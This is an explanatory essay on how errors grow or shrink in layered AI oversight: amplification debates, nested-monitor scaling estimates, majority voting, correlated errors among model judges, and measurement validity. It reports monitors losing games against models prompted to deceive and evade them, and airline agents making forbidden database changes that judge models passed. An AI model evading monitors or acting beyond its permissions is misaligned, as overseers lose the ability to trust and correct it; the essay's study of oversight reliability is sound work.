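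Christiano agreed that aligned parts are not enough to make an aligned whole. In Christiano's view, a system becomes misaligned when something in it optimizes for the wrong thing. The plan is therefore to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them to make them more capable without introducing harmful optimization, and repeat. Christiano accepted that well-meaning agents could still carry out such optimization together, and thought the disagreement was about how far intellectual work can be divided. Experiments on simple tasks might help settle it.

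Yudkowsky also questioned a comparison between amplification and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Like amplification, AlphaGo improves by learning to predict the results of its own longer searches, but the rules of Go determine who has won. A network that learned only to predict its own later opinions would have no outside signal of whether it was improving. Christiano and colleagues note the same difference between their method and AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but that people would eventually reach good enough answers.

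Yudkowsky's objection about imitation bears most directly on error growth. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy, but he did not know how fast this guarantee would weaken as the imitation became less exact. That depends on how the imitation differs from the person. An imitation that behaved exactly like Christiano with a slightly lower IQ would probably be safe, but one that only had to fool a human examiner would offer no protection against anything the examiner couldn't detect. Amplification also requires imitating whole groups of imitations, and the person's good character would have to survive both steps.

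Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible and said the approach did not depend on it. Imperfect imitations would make many mistakes, but the goal was for those mistakes to make a system less capable without making it misaligned. This would require a smarter overseer with some insight into the agent's reasoning, and ways to find situations where the agent would behave badly. If either proved impossible, Christiano would be largely convinced the approach was doomed.

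Neither of them had measurements, but their exchange gives another reason to distrust an average error rate. If an imitation's mistakes are concentrated where the examiner cannot see them, the examiner's figures are a poor measure of the harm, even with a large sample.

### A model of nested oversight

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely a scheme of this kind is to succeed. A trusted model monitors a somewhat stronger one. If the monitoring succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted monitor of an even stronger one, and so on up to the system that people ultimately want to oversee. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

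They treat each step as a game between the monitor and a model that tries to evade it, and calculate the monitor's chance of winning from Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A player rated *d* points below the opponent wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

which is 9% for a gap of 400 points. Each AI model has a general rating for its overall ability and separate ratings for how well it plays each side of the game. The calculation assumes that the game ratings rise in a straight line with the general rating.

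In one example, both lines have a slope of 1, so an extra point of general ability is worth one point in the game to either side. The final system is 500 points above the first monitor in general ability but only 300 points above it in the game, so a monitor would have a 200-point advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability. With a single step, the monitor is 300 points behind and wins 15% of the time. With two steps, each opponent is 250 points stronger in general ability, which leaves each monitor only 50 points behind in the game. With three steps, each monitor is slightly ahead.

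| Steps | Monitor's position in each game | Chance of winning each game | Chance of winning them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points behind | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 points behind | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 33 points ahead | 55% | 16% |
| 5 | 100 points ahead | 64% | 11% |
| 10 | 150 points ahead | 70% | 3% |

Two steps are best here. A monitor's advantage can't exceed 200 points however small the steps are, so it can't win more than 76% of the time. A long enough series of such games will almost certainly include a loss. Someone who tested only individual steps would see the win rate rise from 15% to 70% while the chain as a whole became much less reliable.

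Extra layers can also help a great deal. If the general gap is 2,000 points and the gap in the game is 500, a single step succeeds 5% of the time, while ten steps succeed 99% of the time because each monitor then has an advantage of 1,300 points. If the two gaps are equal, a monitor has no advantage over an opponent of equal ability, and a single step is best. The model therefore doesn't support a general rule that more layers mean more errors. Splitting a large gap works well when each smaller step is nearly certain to succeed.

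Engels and colleagues found nothing close to that certainty in the four games they tested. For a general gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, they estimated success rates of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for inspecting code and 9.4% for a wargame. The rates fall further for stronger systems. The debate rate is less impressive than it looks, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. Repetition adds to the danger if a single failure means losing control permanently. Even with a 1% failure rate per round, the chance of still being in control would fall to half after 69 rounds.

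These are rough estimates. The experiments covered only single steps, and the figures for longer chains assume that the straight lines fitted to those results continue. Engels and colleagues prompted the models to be deceptive, whereas a more realistic test might train them to be. They measured general ability using scores from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, and consider this measure imperfect. They also note that real steps may depend on one another in ways that increase or reduce the errors.

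That dependence could matter a lot. If each of three steps succeeds 55% of the time, the product is 16.6%, but the true chance that all three succeed could be anywhere from zero to 55%. The product can therefore be too pessimistic, most of all when the steps always succeed or fail together, which gives the 55%. When several reviewers check the same output, multiplying their failure rates is usually too optimistic, because it ignores the errors they all tend to miss. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) warns that a bound calculated by assuming independence can look reassuring even when the assumption is false, with no sign of the problem. It adds that a reliability figure applies only to the model versions tested, so reliability has to be measured again after a model is upgraded.

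Dependence also makes it harder to combine answers in schemes such as amplification. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers safety research in which the answer to each subquestion is a probability, such as the chance that the next AI agent will answer certain questions honestly. Combining these probabilities correctly requires knowing how they are correlated, and the paper argues that existing oversight methods do not handle this satisfactorily.

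### Measurements of error growth

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) ran an early test on a realistic task in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3, which could read only about 1,500 words at a time, to summarize whole novels. A program divided each book into about 200 passages on average. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book, usually after three more rounds. People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing the better of two. Above the first level, they compared each summary with the summaries it was based on and did not consult the book, which took more than 12 hours to read.

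For the final test, two people read each of 40 new books and rated the models' summaries on a seven-point scale. The best model scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on more than 15%, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people. Summaries of whole books were rated significantly lower than the output of any separate step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating at each level.

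That is probably a large part of the explanation, but the final raters also knew more. Some mistakes would have been hard for any earlier rater to see. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the model summarized this as him wanting to marry her. The rest of the chapter shows that he was asking for a dance. A rater who saw only the passage might have accepted the summary, and raters at higher levels would have had no reason to question it. This is a small example of Yudkowsky's point that the whole can go wrong even when every part does its job acceptably.

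Errors in the summaries also made the human feedback used for training less reliable at higher levels, because raters agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Training on every level worked no better than training on the first section of each book, which involved only the bottom two levels. The last model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than its predecessor, though Wu and colleagues couldn't explain why and did not rule out a bug. They thought letting raters consult the original text might have reduced the accumulation of errors.

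Later work supports a version of that idea. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, note that merging summaries in stages produces unfaithful results even with the best models. When they gave Llama 3.1 models relevant material from the source document at the merging stage, the summaries became consistently more faithful. In *SPD-RAG* (2026), each agent reads one document, and the system uses the same method to combine the agents' findings. The number of levels matters less if the source is still available at the later ones.

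Recursion can also produce fewer errors than doing everything in one pass. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, trained small models to work out who can force a win on a 4×4 Go board. One model called itself to solve each subproblem and received only the answer back. It reproduced the whole search correctly for 91.8% of positions, compared with 73.4% for a model that wrote out everything in a single sequence. When positions required longer searches than those in training, the recursive model's accuracy fell to 38.5% and the other model's to 1.0%. Some of the recursive model's drop may reflect the unfamiliar length of the searches rather than the buildup of small errors.

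The same experiment shows how a verifier can miss such errors. On positions like those in training, the single-sequence model gave the right result 96.9% of the time, but it did so with a valid search only 81.6% of the time. Because there are only two possible results, a faulty search often ends in the right one. The recursive model gave the right result 99.2% of the time, so checking only the result would make the two models look almost equally good.

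Some errors appear only at greater depth. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) tested language models that can call themselves and found that accuracy dropped when those calls could make further calls. In one task, a model was supposed to find information in a long text, but the deeper calls produced scientific constants from its training data. This error began in the deeper calls rather than growing from a small slip in an earlier layer, so testing one level of calls would not have revealed it.

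An extra layer can also improve on the one below. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports that critiques of critiques helped people judge both human and AI work. It suggests this is partly because people find it easier to compare two judgments than to assess an answer from scratch. AI critics did not show the same benefit, and tended to add up the judgments from lower levels instead of looking for critical errors. An evaluator that only adds up earlier judgments is unlikely to correct a mistake that most of them share.

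## The view that redundancy keeps errors small

Christiano's remedy for growing errors resembles the computer hardware technique of doing the work several times and taking the majority answer. In 1952, the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a circuit can compute reliably even if each of its parts sometimes fails. By the same reasoning, a long validation chain could stay accurate if each layer contained several verifiers. The mathematics holds when the verifiers fail independently. Experiments with human programmers and AI models show that they usually don't, although redundancy often helps anyway.

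### Majority votes and von Neumann's threshold

Suppose three verifiers judge the same output, each is wrong with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3*a*²(1 − *a*), and the chance that all three are wrong is *a*³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability

3*a*² − 2*a*³.

If three verifiers err independently and each is wrong 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If each is wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong only 0.03% of the time. But voting increases the error rate when each verifier is wrong more than half the time. If each is wrong 60% of the time, for example, the majority is wrong 64.8% of the time.

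Something also has to combine the votes. A short program will rarely miscount, but a person or model that reads three reviews and writes a final verdict can get it wrong. If this voter reverses the majority's verdict with probability ε, the error becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3*a*² − 2*a*³),

which is equivalent to the formula that Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, give for von Neumann's majority gates. With three verifiers at 10% error, a voter with 1% error gives 3.7%. A voter with 10% error gives 12.2%, which is worse than using one verifier and no vote.

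Further rounds of voting cannot bring the error below the voter's error rate, ε. The error levels off at just over 1% for a voter with 1% error, at 5.9% for one with 5% and at 31% for one with 15%. Once ε reaches 1/6, or about 16.7%, voting no longer helps. This threshold comes from verifiers that are barely better than guessing, whose error is ½ − *x* for some small *x*. Their majority has an error of about ½ − 1.5*x*, so voting multiplies their advantage over guessing by 1.5. The voter's mistakes multiply it by 1 − 2ε, and the product of the two factors exceeds 1 only if ε is below 1/6. Voting never multiplies the advantage by more than 1.5, so a voter above the threshold makes any set of better-than-chance verifiers less reliable.

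Von Neumann saw that his method would fail at this point. In 1991, Hajek and Weller proved that every other method fails there too, at least for tree-shaped circuits built from three-input gates. Evans and Schulman extended the proof to gates with any odd number of inputs, and their formula gives a threshold of 23.3% for five inputs and 29.7% for nine. Von Neumann's own construction needed gates with error rates below 0.73%, because the computing gates added errors between votes.

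In the earlier chain of copies, where each layer reversed 10% of the verdicts it received, the error reached 45% after ten links. Suppose each evaluator instead received the majority verdict of three separate evaluators below it, and still reversed 10% of the time. The error would then level off at 14.6%, however long the chain became. But keeping all the errors independent would take 19,683 evaluators in the bottom layer of a ten-layer chain. If evaluators shared the ones below them to save money, their errors would no longer be independent.

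### Reliability amplification

Christiano's version, reliability amplification, combines several AI agents that usually act as their users intend into a group that does so more often. He meant it to run alongside iterated amplification. Three agents discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each agent then approves any proposals it finds acceptable, and the group chooses at random among those with the most approvals.

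Suppose each of three agents has a small chance *e* of acting against its users' interests. The probability that two or more are bad is about 3*e*², and voting can't help in those cases. The probability that only one is bad is much higher, about 3*e*. If the group then chose among the three proposals at random, it would pick the bad one a third of the time, and the failure rate would still be about *e*. The rate is lower if the good agents can recognize good proposals even some of the time. If they always can, only the cases with two or more bad agents remain, and the failure rate falls to the order of *e*².

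In the earlier example, where each answer depends on ten decisions, a 1% failure rate grew to 10% and then 63%. With a perfect vote on every decision, the first answer would fail 0.3% of the time, and an answer built from ten of these would fail 0.03% of the time. But this improvement requires the agents' initial failure rate to be below about 3.5%. If they start at 5%, the rate rises to 7% after one round and 13% after two, because combining ten decisions adds more failures than voting removes.

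Voting also takes time that agents could have spent on their own proposals, so it makes the group less capable. Christiano's scheme therefore requires amplification to gain more capability for each unit of reliability it loses than voting gives up for each unit it restores. For example, suppose amplification adds three units of capability and multiplies the failure rate by 10, while a vote removes one unit of capability and divides the failure rate by 4. Undoing the loss of reliability takes the equivalent of about 1.7 votes, which leaves a net gain of about 1.3 units. If a vote only halved the failure rate, it would take about 3.3 votes, and the system would end up less capable than it started. Christiano thought the condition was plausible but far from certain.

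Christiano also argued that this is harder than ordinary redundant computing, where working copies can agree on a single right answer. An agent's task may have many good answers. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks at random. If the good agents can't recognize one another's answers as good, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%. Long plans are harder still, since three agents may have three good but incompatible plans. Once the group takes the first step of one plan, the group depends on the agent that devised that plan, unless the agents can agree on a shared plan that any of them could continue.

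The scheme also assumes that the agents have similar abilities. Three agents are nearly three times as likely as one to include a bad agent. If that agent can out-argue the other two, the group may be less reliable than a single agent.

Finally, every copy may fail on the same inputs. A clever argument that misleads one copy of a model will probably mislead ten. Christiano treated this as a separate problem and hoped to solve it by dividing questions into pieces too simple to contain such an argument. Voting alone can't solve it, and an average error rate doesn't show how serious it is. If a verifier has a 10% chance of error on every item, a vote among three copies reduces the error to 2.8%. If it always fails on the same tenth of items, the error stays at 10%. If it fails 80% of the time on one-eighth of items and never on the rest, its average error is again 10%, but voting raises it to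 11.2%.

### The cost of partly shared errors

Errors can also be partly shared. Suppose three verifiers each have a 10% chance of error on any case. In half of the cases they are all right or all wrong together, and in the rest they err independently. The majority is wrong 10% of the time in the first half and 2.8% in the second, for an average of 6.4%. Adding verifiers reduces only the 2.8% figure, so even a very large panel would be wrong 5% of the time.

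Shared errors reduce the reliability of a unanimous verdict even more. In this example, a unanimous verdict is wrong 5.8% of the time, compared with about 0.14% if all three errors were independent.

A standard way to describe the loss is to ask how many independent votes a panel is worth. If *k* verifiers have equal error rates and every pair of them has an error correlation of φ, their average error varies as much as it would for

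*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent verifiers. The three verifiers above have an error correlation of 0.5, so they are worth 1.5 votes. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/φ, which here is two.

### Experiments with independently written programs

Engineers tried redundancy in software long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight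 and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the rest each succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Students from both universities made each of the shared faults, so local teaching does not explain them.

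About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of the task. Others forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is zero as well as when it is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. They suggested, among other explanations, that testing tends to catch individual slips but miss misconceptions that many programmers share. If so, a validation chain that selects programs by testing could make the programs that pass more accurate but also more alike in their remaining errors.

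Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, and their results support both parts of this conclusion. They generated 69 programs using different agents, models and programming languages, and 48 passed the 200 tests. Across a million further tests, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different languages did not prevent this. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 had failures on exactly the same inputs.

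Even so, voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which had 10,469 failures, more than half the total. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times. Voting can't correct an error that most of the group makes, and many of the programs had made the same geometric mistake. They computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

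### Shared errors among language models

Language models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected at random. Some of this agreement may arise because question writers include tempting wrong answers, but errors shared for that reason harm a vote just as much as errors caused by a shared flaw in training.

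Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after allowing for shared developers and designs. They also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Models better than the grader scored too low. Weaker models scored too high, because a wrong answer counted as right when the grader had made the same mistake.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine such models from seven developers judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, Kohli took the majority label from 100 people as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. For these items and three other sets, Kohli then estimated how accurate the panel would have been if the judges had kept their individual error rates but voted independently.

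| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Accuracy if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between sentences (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Relation between sentences (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which hypothesis fits (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which answer is better (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the first task, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02%. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39 across companies and about 0.44 within them, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to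 reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Judges can fail together because some items are harder. To test this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree, and the average correlation fell to 0.06. Difficulty for people therefore explains only a small part of the overlap, although the items that are hard for models may not be the ones that divide people. Some of the shared errors may also be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, assuming annotators are interchangeable.

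Comparing a panel with its best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because one needs the right answers to know which judge is best. On the first task, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so a developer would still do better with the panel than with a judge chosen at random. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used model judges to check product labels, 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel outperformed every one of them. The number of effective votes mainly shows how little each agreeing judge should add to one's confidence, and it doesn't settle whether a panel is worth using.

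Other measurements support Kohli's general finding, though the amount of overlap varies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent votes. The overlap was greater among the most accurate judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system appeared significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

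Better voting rules may recover some of the lost accuracy. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and estimating each judge's error pattern, but the best stable result closed only 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one. *CARE* (2026) instead models the influences that judges share, such as common training data, and tries to separate them from the quality of the answer. It proves that, under certain assumptions, this can work without any correct labels. Gupta and Joshi say it is still unclear how much such methods help, and note that neither study tested them in training. They also cite evidence that an answer checker's failures on eight answers to the same question were correlated at 0.53, though the question's difficulty may explain part of this.

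### References and judges that confirm their own mistakes

Sometimes the two results being compared come from the same source. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, built a benchmark in which AI agents write engineering software from a specification. For some tasks, a reference program produced the expected answers, so running that program through the verifier gave perfect agreement but only compared the program with itself. One reference program had a timing error that contradicted an example in its own specification. Liu and colleagues found it only when three models produced identical logs that differed from the expected one by a single step.

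In that case, agreement among models exposed a faulty reference, but agreement can also mislead. In another task, four programs agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The shape's edges crossed, and the program that generated the reference had repaired the shape before measuring it, while the grading code had not. Agreement among candidates is therefore a good reason to investigate the reference, but overruling it requires better evidence. Liu and colleagues recommend working out some expected answers by hand to catch such errors earlier.

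A judge model can create a similar problem when it supplies its own reference. A judge that reads a candidate answer first may be swayed by it, so one defense is for the judge to solve the task before seeing the candidate and accept only a matching answer. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) tested this defense on small programming tasks. In each run, a model wrote 96 candidate programs in batches of eight, and the two with the best scores were the starting point for the next batch. The scores combined visible tests with the judge's opinion. Gozel also ran hidden tests that did not affect the search.

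In one task, the program had to merge overlapping or touching intervals. With an ordinary judge, 90 of the 96 candidates in one run and 93 in another scored well but failed the hidden tests. The judge praised the line that wrongly merged intervals with a gap between them. When the judge had to solve the task first, the number fell to zero in both runs.

On a second task, reading durations written as text, the same defense increased the number of bad programs with high scores from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted badly formatted text, so programs with the same fault matched it. In one run, the programs ended up passing two-thirds of the hidden tests, the same share as the judge's solution. Solving the task first made the judge independent of the candidate, but its verdict still relied on its own ability.

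Gozel found a cheap way to check that ability: have the judge solve each task a few times and run the hidden tests on its solutions. The judge never solved the duration task in three attempts, and solved the interval task only once in three. It may therefore have rejected the bad programs on the interval task partly by luck, since a different solution could have let them through. A smaller, cheaper model solved the interval task all three times, and as an ordinary judge it wrongly accepted only four of 96 candidates. These results cover too few tasks and runs to show how often the defense works, but they do show that a more powerful judge isn't always safer.

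### Creating and measuring independence

These experiments varied universities, programming languages, companies and prompts, among other things, but none of these changes was enough to create independence. Changing the information or the method seems to work better. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, recorded 2,160 conversations in which AI agents handled customer requests for an airline or a shop. A judge model that read each conversation twice gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. The second reading therefore revealed almost nothing about the judge's mistakes.

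In a sample of 120 conversations, human annotators confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database, such as canceling a booking against the airline's rules. The judge passed at least ten of them, and a stronger judge passed six. A simple program caught all 11 by checking for database changes when none was expected. The program had an advantage because the benchmark specified whether to expect a change, information that a real service would often lack. But it also checked the database record, where the error was visible, while the judges read a polite and apparently successful conversation.

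A different kind of check can be useful even when it has little effect on average independence. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), replacing one of seven model judges with the result of a separate verification step did not measurably change the number of effective votes, but it improved accuracy by more than ten percentage points on items where the judges had split four to three. Only 199 of the panel's 569 errors were on these close votes, and the replacement leaves the errors backed by larger majorities. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses some of those by identifying when a panel's agreement on a factual claim is especially risky and sending those approvals to be checked against evidence.

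The independence of references also depends on who produced them and from what data. If a second author writes the tests from the specification without seeing the solution, one person's misreading won't affect both the tests and the solution. But as Knight and Leveson's students showed, this doesn't remove misconceptions that both authors already hold.

Measuring independence requires some items with trusted answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to estimate each judge's accuracy, find shared errors and choose a voting method before applying it to new data. In Kohli's experiments, the number of effective votes stabilized with about 200 items. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a more specific measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong.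 It compares this with the rate expected from their separate error rates and from how often other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide.

A simpler warning sign is that a panel's members agree with one another much more than with the facts. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked models to predict the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. After correcting for chance, judges with different models or prompts agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the actual results. Sixteen votes from one of these panels were worth about two or three independent votes.

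Such measurements work best when errors are common. If two programs each fail independently once in 10,000 cases, they will fail together once in 100 million, and confirming this would take hundreds of millions of tests. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the failure rates that life-critical software requires, and that the informal arguments for assuming it are too weak.

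## The view that a measure can outgrow the standard that first validated it

A verifier that was first trusted only because it matched a mediocre reference can come to deserve more trust than the reference, even though adding verifiers doesn't improve the reference itself. For example, people first trusted thermometers because they roughly matched the sense of touch, and now trust them over it. The classic account of how this can happen comes from psychology in the 1950s, when testers had to justify tests of qualities such as anxiety without any correct answers to check them against.

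### Criterion validity and construct validity

A test has *criterion validity* to the extent that its scores agree with another measure, the criterion, that people already accept. A multiple-choice spelling test has it if pupils' scores match their results in dictation. Checking a judge model against human labels tests the model's criterion validity. This method works well unless the criterion is itself in question, in which case someone has to validate it against a better one, and then that one against another. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) uses the phrase "infinite frustration" for this search for ever more ultimate standards.

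Their answer was construct validity. A *construct* is an attribute, such as proneness to anxiety, that people supposedly have and that affects how they do on a test. Instead of relying on one criterion, the tester collects many kinds of evidence and asks which attribute would explain them all. Suppose scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating, but not to show that it measures anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition instead. The case for anxiety is stronger if the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and with how much painful electric shocks impair people's thinking. Negligible correlations with social class and career aims also help, since a test of ambition would probably correlate with them.

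No single measure in such a set has to be the right one. Cronbach and Meehl imagine comparing four tests of "compulsive rigidity" with a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rates one easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, which is hardly better evidence than a test score. If all five measures correlate positively, it is reasonable to conclude that they have something in common, and arbitrary to treat the psychiatrist's ratings as the standard and the tests as approximations.

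Other psychologists had suggested that if a new test predicts the scores on an established one, the evidence for the old test also applies to the new one. Cronbach and Meehl also warned that this is safe only if almost no reliable variance in either test is independent of the other. Reliable variance is the part of the differences between people's scores that would recur if they took the test again. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.9. If 10% of the variance in each is random noise, 0.9 is the highest correlation they could have, and they are interchangeable. If only 1% is noise, about 17% of each test's variance is reliable but unrelated to the other test. The old test's success in predicting, say, job performance might come entirely from that 17%, and then the new test would not share it. For the same reason, if one measure correlates strongly with a second, and the second with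 a third, the first and third are guaranteed only a weak correlation.

### The bootstraps effect

Cronbach and Meehl argued that a test built to match one criterion may eventually have greater construct validity than the criterion itself. They called this the "bootstraps" effect.

The first example is the thermometer. The idea of temperature arose because some objects feel hotter than others. People found that a column of mercury tended to rise when things felt hotter, and then that observers using mercury agreed well with one another. The thermometer also made nature look more regular. Samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and the pressure of a gas rose almost in a straight line with the mercury. Finally, the kinetic theory of heat, which describes the motion of invisibly small particles, explained why mercury expands as it gets hotter. By then touch, the original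 standard, had become a minor and rather unreliable source of evidence.

The second example is Alfred Binet's intelligence scale. Psychologists first valued it because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments. Without that agreement, they would have dropped it, as they had dropped reaction time and other earlier measures of ability. But by 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained about how stupid the child was, psychologists accepted the score unless they found a mistake in the testing. They then looked for whatever was holding back the child's work or distorting the teachers' judgment, such as personality or poor study skills.

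The thermometer is a much stronger case than the intelligence test. Observers agreed on its readings, the readings gave more regular laws, and the kinetic theory explained them. Cronbach and Meehl mention no comparable theory for intelligence. A test that departs from teachers' judgments may measure something else rather than the same thing better. Still, the psychologists in the example were obliged to explain the disagreement, and the case for the test would weaken if they kept failing to. Such disagreements are easy to explain for thermometers. Caves feel warmer in winter than in summer, although a thermometer shows the opposite, because skin responds to the contrast with the air outside.

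### Checking a thermometer without a better one

Scientists took a long time to establish which thermometers to trust. Inferring temperature from the height of a liquid requires a law relating the two, but testing that law requires knowing the temperature. Chang (2004), in *Inventing Temperature*, calls this the problem of nomic measurement. The choice of liquid mattered in practice because thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50°C, one filled with alcohol read 44°C and one filled with water read 26°C.

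In 1772, Jean-André De Luc published a test of which liquid makes the most accurate thermometer. He mixed equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which should give a temperature halfway between the two. On a scale where water boils at 80, the mercury thermometer read 38.6 instead of 40, while alcohol read 33.7 and water 19.2, so mercury seemed clearly the most accurate. But the test assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. The chemist John Dalton rejected this assumption, and checking it would have required a thermometer already known to be accurate.

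In the 1840s, Victor Regnault applied a more modest test by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, as they should if the type is accurate. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350°C, mercury read 354.0 in one kind of glass and 360.5 in another. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340°C, so Regnault used air thermometers above 100°C. His apparatus still included a mercury thermometer, a weaker proxy, to measure the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes, but the tubes held so little air that an error there hardly affected the result.

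Regnault's test needed almost no theory of heat, but Chang notes that it could have been inconclusive, because every type of thermometer might have failed, or two types might have passed but disagreed with each other. Self-consistency is also a weak requirement for an AI evaluator. Im's judge model, for example, was self-consistent but often disagreed with the benchmark's own scoring.

Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, contrasts two readings of this history. In the first, which is Chang's, scientists begin with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to develop a more consistent one, and then use the new standard to correct the old. Chang calls this *epistemic iteration*. Later thermometers are better by criteria internal to the practice, such as consistency and precision, but we can't say that they come closer to the true temperature, because we have access to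 it only through such instruments. Bas van Fraassen makes a similar point when he remarks that before anyone has built a thermometer, "there is no thermometer to settle that question." If the same applies to AI evaluation, a validation chain could become more consistent without anyone being able to say that it was getting closer to the target.

Isaac accepts the history but argues that successful measurement does reveal something about the world. Methods with different theoretical assumptions converge on the same number, and repeated measurements grow closer together. Scientists can't produce this agreement just by redefining their terms, because the distance between two numbers is fixed before anyone uses them to represent a temperature. Isaac's main example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole (a standard amount of a substance). Jean Perrin calculated it from the random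 jittering of particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan, who treated that jittering as noise, measured the charge of one electron with drops of oil and divided the known charge of a mole of electrons by the result. Other physicists used the radiation from hot bodies and the blue of the sky. Early results from different methods often agreed only on the order of magnitude, but by 2014 physicists knew the constant to at least nine significant figures.

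All these methods assumed that matter is made of particles, so Isaac counts their agreement as this kind of evidence only for the number, which none of them assumed, and not for particles. Similarly, if every judge model on a panel favors longer answers, their agreement is no evidence that longer answers are better. Isaac also excludes mere categories and rankings from measurement, since people can often make those fit by redrawing boundaries. Pass-or-fail verdicts are categories and leaderboard positions are rankings, so the argument from agreement gives them less support than it gives thermometers.

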